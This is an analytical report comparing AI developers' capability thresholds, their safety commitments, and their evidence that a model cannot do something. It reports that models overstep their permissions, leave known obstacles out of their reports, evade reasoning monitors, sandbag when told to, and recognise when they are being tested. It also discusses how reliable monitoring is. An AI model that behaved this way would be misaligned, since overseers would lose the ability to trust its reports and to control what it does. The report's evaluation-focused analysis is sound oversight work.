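Developers' definitions of the biology levels differ in whom the model helps and what that person could then do. The levels still look easier to match because every developer worries about roughly the same event, someone using a model to make a weapon that kills many people. The definitions below are shortened. Those for OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft use wording METR collected in December 2025, and the two Anthropic levels come from Anthropic's 2026 policy.

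| Level | Who gets the help | What they could then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no one if the model runs the equipment | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the production of a regulated or new one |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Make and use known weapons |
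| Anthropic, CB-2 | Capable attackers, such as teams with expert backing | Make and use new weapons |
| Google, CBRN Uplift Level 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale in Google's reference scenarios |
| Meta, first outcome | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Obtain known weapons of medium impact |
| Microsoft, High | Someone with a science or engineering education, or an expert | Develop and deliver a known threat, or a new one in the expert's case |

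The companies' levels roughly agree for an ability as simple as guiding a biology undergraduate through making a known pathogen. If a model could do this and nothing more dangerous, OpenAI and Microsoft would both call it High, and it would fall under Anthropic's CB-1. Google would also need to estimate the resulting harm, because its level depends on the scale of the damage in its scenarios.

Now suppose another model is useless to undergraduates but helps an expert develop a new threat that is only moderately dangerous. Microsoft would rate this model High. OpenAI would not, because its High level concerns novices and known threats, and it would not rate the model Critical either, because that level requires the new threat to be highly dangerous.

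If a model connected to laboratory equipment could produce a regulated pathogen from start to finish by itself, it would be Critical under OpenAI's definition, even though the pathogen is already known. Anthropic reserves CB-2 for new weapons, so this capability alone would not put the model at that level. The same model could therefore be at OpenAI's highest biology level and Anthropic's lower one.

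Anthropic's upper level has also changed. In the version of its policy that METR collected in 2025, the level was called CBRN-4 and covered substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme, such as by designing a new weapon or speeding up existing processes. A model that could only speed up work on known weapons might have met that threshold but would not meet CB-2. Comparing ratings on Claude cards from 2025 and 2026 therefore requires checking the definitions first.

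These definitions also show that OpenAI and Anthropic describe fairly similar positions in biology, although the first table lists one as "reached" and the other as "not reached". GPT-6.2 Astra has reached OpenAI's level for help with known weapons but not its level for new ones. Mythos 5.2 has not reached Anthropic's level for new weapons either, partly because experts found its scientific judgement poor. Anthropic's lower level, then called CBRN-3, covers known weapons. The company switched on its safeguards for that level in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached it.

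The companies' different baselines complicate even this reading. OpenAI measures a novice's gain against the tools available in 2021, and Google against a world without generative AI. With a fixed baseline, a model does not look safer merely because rival models already offer the same help. Meta bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which seems to make them harder to reach as similar tools spread. This approach helps Meta judge how much difference its own release would make, but it is less useful for judging how much an attacker can now do.

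### What happens after a model crosses a threshold

OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards before release for models rated High. For models rated Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the company planned to offer a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a small group approved under a programme called Daybreak Red. It also expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment for internal training and evaluation. In biology, it has begun preparing for a Critical model by working through four representative scenarios, though none of its models has reached that level.

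Anthropic handles much of the misuse risk by selling one model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone, and its safeguards block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards, through verification programmes that Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as recently expanded.

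Anthropic imposes these restrictions on a model that it places below both CB-2 and Tier 2, so readers can't infer from restricted access that a model has reached a developer's upper threshold. The restrictions also changed while the rating stayed the same. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says that its safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that the requests it stopped blocking were mostly harmless, but readers can't confirm this from the rating.

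When a model reaches a tracked level, Google carries out an assessment and applies mitigations in proportion to the risk, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's review of the policy. Version 3.1 also raised the security standard for misuse risks. The new standard starts from Security Level 2, as defined by the research organisation RAND, and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. In the Argon report, Google said it had put new mitigations in place because of the model's improved capabilities, although it had not concluded that the model had reached a critical level.

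Anthropic had pledged to pause development if a model reached a capability threshold without adequate safeguards, and METR's 2025 comparison listed it among eight developers with conditions for doing so. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) and *The end of voluntary pauses* (Transformer, 2026) reported the change. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy centers on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

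This makes Anthropic's decision in November harder to interpret. A company that had promised to stop if its safeguards were inadequate would have had to show that they were adequate once it met the AI research threshold. Under the new policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold and continue for competitive reasons. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report on an earlier version of the prospectus, says that Anthropic was considering another change to the policy to preserve human control over the development of its models. Anthropic also said that it did not expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. This statement of its limits is useful, but weaker than a commitment to stop.

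OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It has also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Unlike Anthropic's change, which affects whether Anthropic would pause, this clause affects how much protection a High or Critical rating requires.

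There is a reasonable argument for both provisions. If a careful company stops and its rivals carry on, the dangerous capability still arrives, and the careful company has less influence over how. But a pledge that gives way under competition will probably fail when it is hardest to keep. It also lets each company judge whether its lead is big enough, or a rival's safeguards bad enough, to change what it owes the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone. The company will admit outside evaluators, but it expects the rest of the industry to join in anything more demanding.

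### GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also hold a model back for reasons that have little to do with its capability ratings. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved the release in late September, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In the internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do.

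OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite a Critical rating in cybersecurity, then withheld its successor because of how that model behaved. Readers could not have predicted this from the four columns of the first table, where OpenAI's entry in the most relevant column is "not rated".

Capability still matters to such a decision, because it determines how much damage a disobedient model can do. A weak model that ignores the limits of its task may delete some files, while one that can break into well-defended systems might attack another company's network to finish its work. A developer therefore has reason to demand better behaviour from a model as the model's capability ratings rise, and a framework could set an alignment standard for each capability level.

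OpenAI's framework has no threshold for misalignment, which makes the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November difficult to assess. The company reported that the 6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI may have had good reasons for releasing this model and withholding GPT-6.1, but outsiders can't check the two decisions against a common standard.

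### Would one scale be better?

Developers have a serious case for keeping their own scales. They sell different products and disagree about which harms a model could plausibly cause. A company that lets people download its models can't rely on safeguards that users can remove, while a company that runs its models on its own servers can monitor how customers use them. Nobody yet knows which threat models are right, and a variety of scales protects against a shared mistake. For example, OpenAI has stopped rating persuasion, but Google still includes harmful manipulation. If the industry had adopted OpenAI's list, Google might have had less reason to keep testing for manipulation.

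Regulators have so far left this choice to the companies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess their own thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, but it does not prescribe common tiers.

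That last requirement addresses a weakness that OpenAI's scale now has in cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are both rated Critical, the framework's highest level. Mowshowitz reads the test results as showing a moderate improvement between them, which the identical ratings don't reflect, and he suggests that OpenAI may need a further level. Differences in threat models can't account for this problem, because both models come from the same company.

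Separate scales are hardest to justify when the threat is the same. A novice who wants to make a known pathogen poses the same danger whichever company's model he uses. If two developers set different thresholds for that danger, a government can't tell from their ratings which model needs attention first, and a customer can't tell whether one company's model is more capable or the company is merely stricter. Separate scales also make it easier for a company to choose a definition that its next model will not meet. Mowshowitz asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind in both its biology and its cyber decisions, though he doesn't accuse the company of choosing definitions this way.

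A single compulsory scale would probably go too far, because developers have often had to correct their thresholds. If a rule had imposed OpenAI's original Critical level for cybersecurity on the whole industry, correcting it would have taken longer. But companies could keep their own levels and still state, for each one, whom the model helps, what that person could do with it, the baseline for comparison, and how much human guidance the model may receive. They could also rate their models against each other's definitions. Anthropic could say whether Mythos 5.2 meets either of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical, and OpenAI could say whether GPT-6.2 Astra can run the kind of sustained attack described in Anthropic's Tier 2. Both companies already collect much of the evidence they would need.

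## How can a report show that a model cannot do something?

No single result can show that a model lacks an ability, whereas one working attack on a hardened browser was enough to show that GPT-6 Astra could carry one out. The developer has to argue from failures, as Anthropic had to when it rated Claude Mythos 5.2 below CB-2, its upper threshold in biology and chemistry. A model that has the ability may still fail because of the test, the elicitation or its own conduct.

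A success can mislead too, for example if the model saw the answers in training. Testers can usually check this by repeating the test with new material, as OpenAI did when it built a second exploit test from recently disclosed flaws. A failure is harder to check, because there is always another prompt or tool the testers haven't tried.

### How developers word a negative claim

Developers use several phrases to report negative findings, and some are much stronger claims than others. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

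| Wording | What the developer claims | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| "We cannot rule out" | The evidence doesn't settle whether the model has the ability | Which safeguards the developer applied in the meantime |
| "We see no indication" | Nothing the developer looked at suggests the ability | Where it looked, and how hard |
| "Did not in our tests" | The model failed at particular tasks under particular conditions | How many attempts it had, with what tools and how much effort |
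| "Lacks a needed skill" | The model can't do one step, and the plan fails without that step | Whether the step is essential, and whether people could do it another way |

"We cannot rule out" is hardly a negative claim. Anthropic used it for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI used it for Astra, and readers learned little from it about what either model could do.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. It then wrote that it saw "no indication" that the model could develop new offensive capabilities in cybersecurity. The value of that statement depends on whether any of the tests gave the model a chance to invent something new. If they only measured how well it found and exploited flaws in existing software, they could not have shown whether it could develop new capabilities.

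The strongest claim is that the model lacks a needed skill, because this explains the failures and predicts that the model will fail at tasks nobody has tried yet. This is the bottleneck argument that the Frontier Model Forum describes. The claim is also the easiest to refute, since one clear demonstration of the skill would be enough.

The wording can shift within a single report. In the summary of its card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities", the level for known weapons. Later in the card, it writes that the model "may cross" this threshold and that it is hard to be fully confident either way. The safeguards are the same in both cases, but anyone who quotes only the summary will present a precautionary judgment as an established finding.

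### What a run of failures can rule out

Suppose a model fails a task in every one of n independent attempts. If its true chance of success is p, the chance of seeing n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When a model fails all n attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is the highest rate at which n straight failures would still happen at least 5% of the time. For 10 failures, the bound is about 26%, so the model could still succeed at about one attempt in four. For 30 failures, it is about 9.5%. Testers would need 299 straight failures to bring it below 1%.

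An attacker may also try more than once. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95^30) of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. The last column of the table combines the two calculations by giving the chance of at least one success in 30 new attempts if the true rate is at the upper bound.

| Failures in a row during testing | Upper bound on success per attempt | Chance of a success in 30 new attempts at that rate |
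|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 59% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 26% |

A report that gives only the average score over single attempts does not show whether a model would solve more tasks with more attempts. Suppose a model scores 5% on 100 tasks. It might solve five of the tasks every time and the other 95 never, so more attempts would change nothing. Or it might have a 5% chance of solving each task on any attempt, so with 30 attempts at each it would solve about 79 of them. To tell these cases apart, readers also need the success rate on each task, or the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in several attempts.

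Both formulas assume the attempts are independent, which is often untrue. If a model fails because it doesn't know some fact, it may make the same mistake 30 times, and the 79% is then too high. If the testers used the same bad prompt in all 30 attempts, the failures show little more than one failure would. The upper bound accounts for chance errors but not for a badly designed test.

Repeated attempts also help an attacker only if he can tell which one worked. An exploit either runs or doesn't, so he can discard the failures with almost no effort. In biology, he might need weeks of laboratory work to check a single design. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts to predict how well RNA sequences would perform in an experiment it knew little about. Anthropic's benchmarks for the task use the average attempt, but one of the eight scored higher than the best of 57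 skilled human participants. Someone without the experimental measurements could not have picked that attempt out from the other seven.

### Anthropic's case that its models fall short of CB-2

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The model would have to fill that role from the weapon's design to its use. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not do this, and named four weaknesses that it considered disqualifying.

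Mythos 5.1 was good at recombining published knowledge but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new, and it tended to settle on the same design however they prompted it. It also had poor strategic judgement, accepting whatever framing the user gave it, proposing overly optimistic plans, and missing how errors build up over a long project. Anthropic had already found both weaknesses in Mythos 5. The testers of Mythos 5.1 also found that it sometimes misreported the findings of real papers, though it almost never invented citations. They found that it misjudged technical detail too, giving estimates without hedging and writing plans that ignored stated limits on space or staff.

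The most direct evidence comes from specialists in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence, who developed attack scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 to 4. A 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists gave it a median score of 2, which meant it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, which supports Anthropic's conclusion because the top of the scale closely matches the threshold. But the chemists' disagreement shows how much the result depends on who does the testing and how they use the model.

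Anthropic also had its own STEM fellows try to design a new or enhanced agent. The model contributed substantially, but reviewers rated the resulting plans only marginally feasible because the practical steps had large gaps. The fellows found that they needed their own expertise to ask questions that got useful answers. They should have needed less of that expertise if the model could replace an expert.

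Another exercise suggests that the gap below CB-2 may be narrower than the list of weaknesses implies. Frontier Design Group, an outside partner, formed five teams, each pairing a PhD-level biologist with someone skilled at using language models, and gave each team 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Both Frontier Design Group and Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. This doesn't contradict the rating, because an ordinary specialist is not one of a handful of world leaders, but it suggests that the model can already replace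 some scarce expertise.

The automated tests don't support the negative claim either. Anthropic used two, the RNA task and one in which the model predicts whether altered virus shells will assemble correctly, and Mythos 5.1 exceeded a benchmark of "notable capability" on both. Anthropic treats success on these tasks as necessary for CB-2 but not sufficient, which is reasonable, since designing a sequence is one small part of such a project. But the case against CB-2 then rests on a small number of people's judgments of the model's work.

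Weak elicitation could explain some of the weaknesses those people saw. They generally used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic had not trained to refuse harmful requests, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version. It found similar weaknesses in the final model and decided that the results still applied, though with modestly less confidence. It also reports that better prompts and tools reduced the failures somewhat, but gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". This finding is more useful than another low score because it addresses the possibility that the testers hadn't tried hard enough.

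For Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, Anthropic relied largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model across the tests and had not improved on "several of the weaknesses" that Anthropic considered disqualifying. That wording leaves open whether it had improved on the others.

Even if a model has all four weaknesses, they rule out a CB-2 rating only because Anthropic defines CB-2 as the ability to replace a top specialist. In an earlier review, *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had narrowed the definition, which a model could previously meet by significantly helping attackers in other ways. He called the new version strictly harder to meet and criticised Anthropic for assuming that scarce expertise was the only bottleneck that mattered. He also noted that Anthropic described the change as a clarification in the system card but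 as a revision in the policy itself.

The June 2026 card for Mythos 5 supports his objection. Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is close to the older wording as Mowshowitz describes it, so the change of definition may have decided the rating. In Anthropic's defence, it still gave Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 stronger biological safeguards than it had applied to weaker models, which reduces the harm if the rating is wrong.

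The claim is also getting harder to maintain. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 seven weeks earlier. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz, who quotes these results, agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2, but he was not convinced that this method would give advance warning of a model that reached it. The number of days saved can rise steadily from one model to the next without changing a conclusion based on a list of disqualifying weaknesses, as long as one weakness remains.

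### A laboratory trial with novices

Expert panels can't show what a novice could do in a laboratory, which is the main concern at the lower biology thresholds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for the core steps of making a virus. One group could use mid-2025 language models, while the other had only the internet.

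Hong and colleagues describe their trial as the largest public randomised trial on the question. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and many were short or had ten or fewer participants. The team registered its design in advance, registered its statistical plan before learning which group was which, and had independent judges assess the results. These precautions make it harder for researchers to choose an analysis afterwards that gives the answer they want.

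Each group had about 76 people. Four people in the group with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the group without them (6.6%). The trial therefore found no sign that the models helped novices complete the whole sequence.

The trial could not rule out a sizeable effect, though. A rough calculation from those counts gives a success rate with the models of 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 2.8. If the models had doubled the novices' chances, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would probably have detected it less than one time in three. So few people finished in either group that one or two more successes would have changed the estimate noticeably.

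The researchers got more information from the individual tasks because more people completed them. Pooling these results, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with a modest harm, no effect or more than a doubling. The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial (post hoc), so the estimate is better treated as a reason for another trial than as a measured benefit.

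The result was useful evidence about the models of its day. Language models already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, but the trial showed that such scores did not guarantee large gains in laboratory work. This is still a good reason to distrust any rating based only on written tests.

The trial, which tested mid-2025 models, is weak evidence that the models of late 2026 cannot help novices. Newer models may give better advice and catch more of a novice's mistakes, and people have had another year to learn how to use them. A positive result would have stayed relevant for longer, because it would have been reasonable to assume that stronger successors could also help novices. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, and Anthropic already treats its strongest models as able to help people with basic training. A developer citing the trial as evidence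 that a new model is safe would first have to explain why that model is no more helpful than the ones tested.

### When the model may know it is being tested

A model may also fail because it has recognised the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It does not make a model fail by itself, but it becomes a problem when the model also tends to behave differently in tests, for instance by sandbagging (performing below its ability).

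Evaluation awareness weakens some negative claims more than others. If a developer claims that a model does not break rules, awareness alone can undermine the claim, because the model may behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. Awareness undermines a claim that the model cannot do a task only if the model also performs worse, on purpose or out of habit, and nobody notices. Positive claims are largely unaffected, because a model cannot pretend its way to a result like Astra's break-in to a hardened browser.

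The simplest measure of test awareness is how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance* reports that Anthropic found Opus 5.5 often seemed to recognize when it was being evaluated. The 5.2 models mentioned the possibility of a test even more often. OpenAI reported more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In both cases the newer model showed more awareness, so the problem seems to be growing along with the capabilities the tests are meant to measure.

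But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reported that the model voiced less awareness of being tested than Opus 4.5 did. It added that further analysis suggested the model could often tell tests from real use even when it said nothing. A falling count may therefore mean that a model recognises fewer tests, or only that it mentions them less. Mowshowitz predicted that later models would become better at recognising tests and mention them less. The first part looks right, but the second does not fit the 5.2 models.

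Developers can also ask a model to underperform and see whether their monitors notice. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected, and that it had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling its reasoning and completing hidden side tasks, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

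None of this shows that either model sandbagged without being asked to. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances of sandbagging, which is more reassuring the more often the monitors would catch it. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is sandbagging. If the monitors would catch a sandbagging model 90% of the time, finding nothing reduces the suspicion to about 1%. If they would catch it only 20% of the time, the suspicion falls only to about 8%. Astra's ability to stay undetected is worrying even if the model never uses it, because it makes a clean monitoring result weaker evidence that the model isn't sandbagging.

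It also leaves room for suspicion whenever results disagree. Mowshowitz thinks sandbagging best explains the conflicting biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra, but this is his inference, and differences between the tests could also explain them.

Showing that a model lacks an ability is hardest when the ability is concealment. Failing the tests isn't enough evidence alone, because a model that is good at concealment might also hide that it is. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic begins its argument about misalignment by claiming that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". It lists among the limitations the possibility that these capabilities are stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes.

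### How developers reply

One way to make failures more informative is to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, as Anthropic did in biology. This doesn't deal with sandbagging, because a model that rarely refuses might still underperform on purpose. Anthropic's version still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic did not think this affected its conclusions much.

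Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. They look for patterns that appear when the model processes a test, which may be visible even when its written reasoning doesn't mention one. They can then suppress a pattern and run the test again, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. If the model behaves about as well as before, its good behaviour probably did not depend on detecting the test. This evidence doesn't rely on the model's own account of itself, but researchers have to find the right pattern first, and suppressing it may also disrupt other processing the model needs for the task.

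Developers also look at how models behave outside tests. When the 5.2 models voiced more suspicion, Anthropic conceded that this made their real behaviour harder to predict. According to Help Net Security, the company said it also drew on monitoring during training, transcripts from internal use, outside testing and research on the models' internal workings. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show, and it monitors Astra's behaviour outside those tests.

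Evidence from real use is most convincing when people depend on the model to do the task well. Anthropic gave most weight to its staff's daily experience with Mythos 5.1 when it decided that the model could not replace its researchers. These staff wanted the model's best work and used it for far more hours than a test would last. A model that was deliberately underperforming would have had to do so every day in front of the people who knew it best. Nobody has comparable experience using a model to design a new weapon, so for CB-2 Anthropic has to rely on harmless projects that need similar skills, such as the crop disease exercise.

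## How do developers project where capabilities are heading?

Safeguards can take months to build, and developers run their most demanding tests only at intervals. A developer that waits for a test to show that a model has crossed a threshold may not have safeguards ready in time. OpenAI came close to this when it gave Astra a precautionary rating in August 2026. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic has a similar deadline in AI research. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) By the time its AI lets it make two years of progress in one, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

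Suppose safeguards take six months to build and a developer tests every three months. If it decides after one test not to start building, it can't have safeguards ready until nine months later. It therefore has to start whenever it expects a model to cross the capability threshold that requires them within nine months, which means estimating how fast capabilities are growing. If that pace doubles, capabilities grow twice as much in the same nine months, and a safety margin that used to be wide enough becomes too narrow.

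Single benchmarks are a poor basis for projecting capabilities. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that models soon learn to ace each new test, and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable. Developers and outside researchers have tried to address this problem by putting models released years apart on one scale.

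### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from many benchmarks at once. It assumes that a model's chance of success on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The formula is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Epoch fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the models' actual scores. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

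For example, suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model with an ability of 140 succeeds 50% of the time, a model at 150 succeeds 88% of the time, and models at 160 and 170 succeed 98% and 99.8% of the time. Going from 140 to 150 adds 38 percentage points, while going from 160 to 170 adds less than two, so this benchmark is almost useless for telling the two strongest models apart.

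Shifting or stretching the whole ECI scale would not change the scores the equation predicts, so Epoch fixes the zero point and unit size by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models and does not directly measure capability in biology, hacking or any other risk area.

Growth on this scale has been fairly steady since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI puts it at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason before answering. The slope ratio, which is the later rate divided by the earlier one, is about 2.3. But the series for non-reasoning models continues until GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so the two series overlap and the ratio partly compares two kinds of model rather than two periods. In another analysis, with models up to December 2025, Epoch AI placed the break in April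 2024, after which growth was 90% faster, a slope ratio of 1.9.

Epoch's published scores allow a rough check on how much the break date matters. The calculation below draws one straight line from GPT-4 (March 2023) to a chosen model and another from that model to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), the latest record-holder in Epoch's data.

| Model at the break | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
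|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 3.0 | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 7.0 | 14.9 | 2.1 |
| o1, December 2024 | 9.3 | 13.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 9.9 | 14.9 | 1.5 |

Moving the break from June to December 2024 cuts the ratio from 5.5 to 1.4 with the same data, because o1-mini and o1 were large jumps. They fall in the new, faster period if the break is in June, but in the old period if it is in December. Drawing lines through just two points exaggerates this effect. A fit to every model in the series would be steadier, but someone would still have to choose the break date or the rule for finding it. A person who picks the break after looking at the curve will tend to pick one that makes the change look large.

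The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from about 121 to 130. If the break is placed at o1-mini, moving only GPT-4's score from one end of that interval to the other changes the slope ratio from 1.4 to 3.4.

### The developers' own versions

Anthropic and OpenAI now compute similar indices on their own models. Their main advantage over Epoch is that they can include unreleased models, so they could notice a change of pace months earlier.

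Anthropic reported a slope ratio of 1.7 in its system card for Haiku 5.5. METR, which spent the autumn studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, recalculated the ratio with newer, unreleased models included. It found a ratio of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look like an acceleration.

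This result depends a good deal on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that capabilities jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise improved at an unchanged pace. Epoch's scores support this reading. Anthropic's models gained about 12.9 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025. From then until Fable 5, they gained about 22.4 points a year, or 1.7 times as much, which matches the ratio in the Haiku card. But if the calculation stops at Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released twelve days before Fable 5, the ratio falls to 1.3.

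One model accounts for more than half of the apparent acceleration in the public scores, and more models are needed to show whether that was a one-time jump or a lasting change of pace. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic had three internal models better than any the public had seen, and METR's higher ratio suggests that the pace has changed. Outsiders have to take this largely on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

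The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's version, called OECI, has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year since late 2024 for Epoch's. A later start date and a different choice of models could explain the whole gap, without any information private to OpenAI. Epoch's public scores for OpenAI's own models also rose about 16.5 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

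An in-house index can also be harder for readers to check. Epoch publishes its scores with their intervals, so anyone can try another break date, as above. Readers can't do that when a developer publishes only a rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that AI developers should have to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Such a rule would be more useful if it covered the underlying scores as well as the rate.

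### Time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, which METR either measures or estimates. METR has models attempt a set of these tasks, fits a logistic curve to each model's success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In METR's first version, the shortest tasks were single steps that took a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and the longest gave experts a full working day to make progress on a problem.

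Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Projecting this growth forward takes one formula. If the horizon is now H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months, but more recent estimates are closer to four. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January 2026 data, estimates about tenfold growth per year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The table compares four-month and seven-month doubling times, starting from 16 hours, roughly METR's figure for Claude Mythos in spring 2026. The last column uses 160 hours because that is about a month of full-time work.

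| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | Time to reach 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 128 hours | 1,024 hours | 13 months |
| 7 months | 52.5 hours | 172 hours | 23 months |

A modest disagreement about past progress leads to widely different projections. After two years, models finish half a year's work in the faster projection and about a month's work in the slower one.

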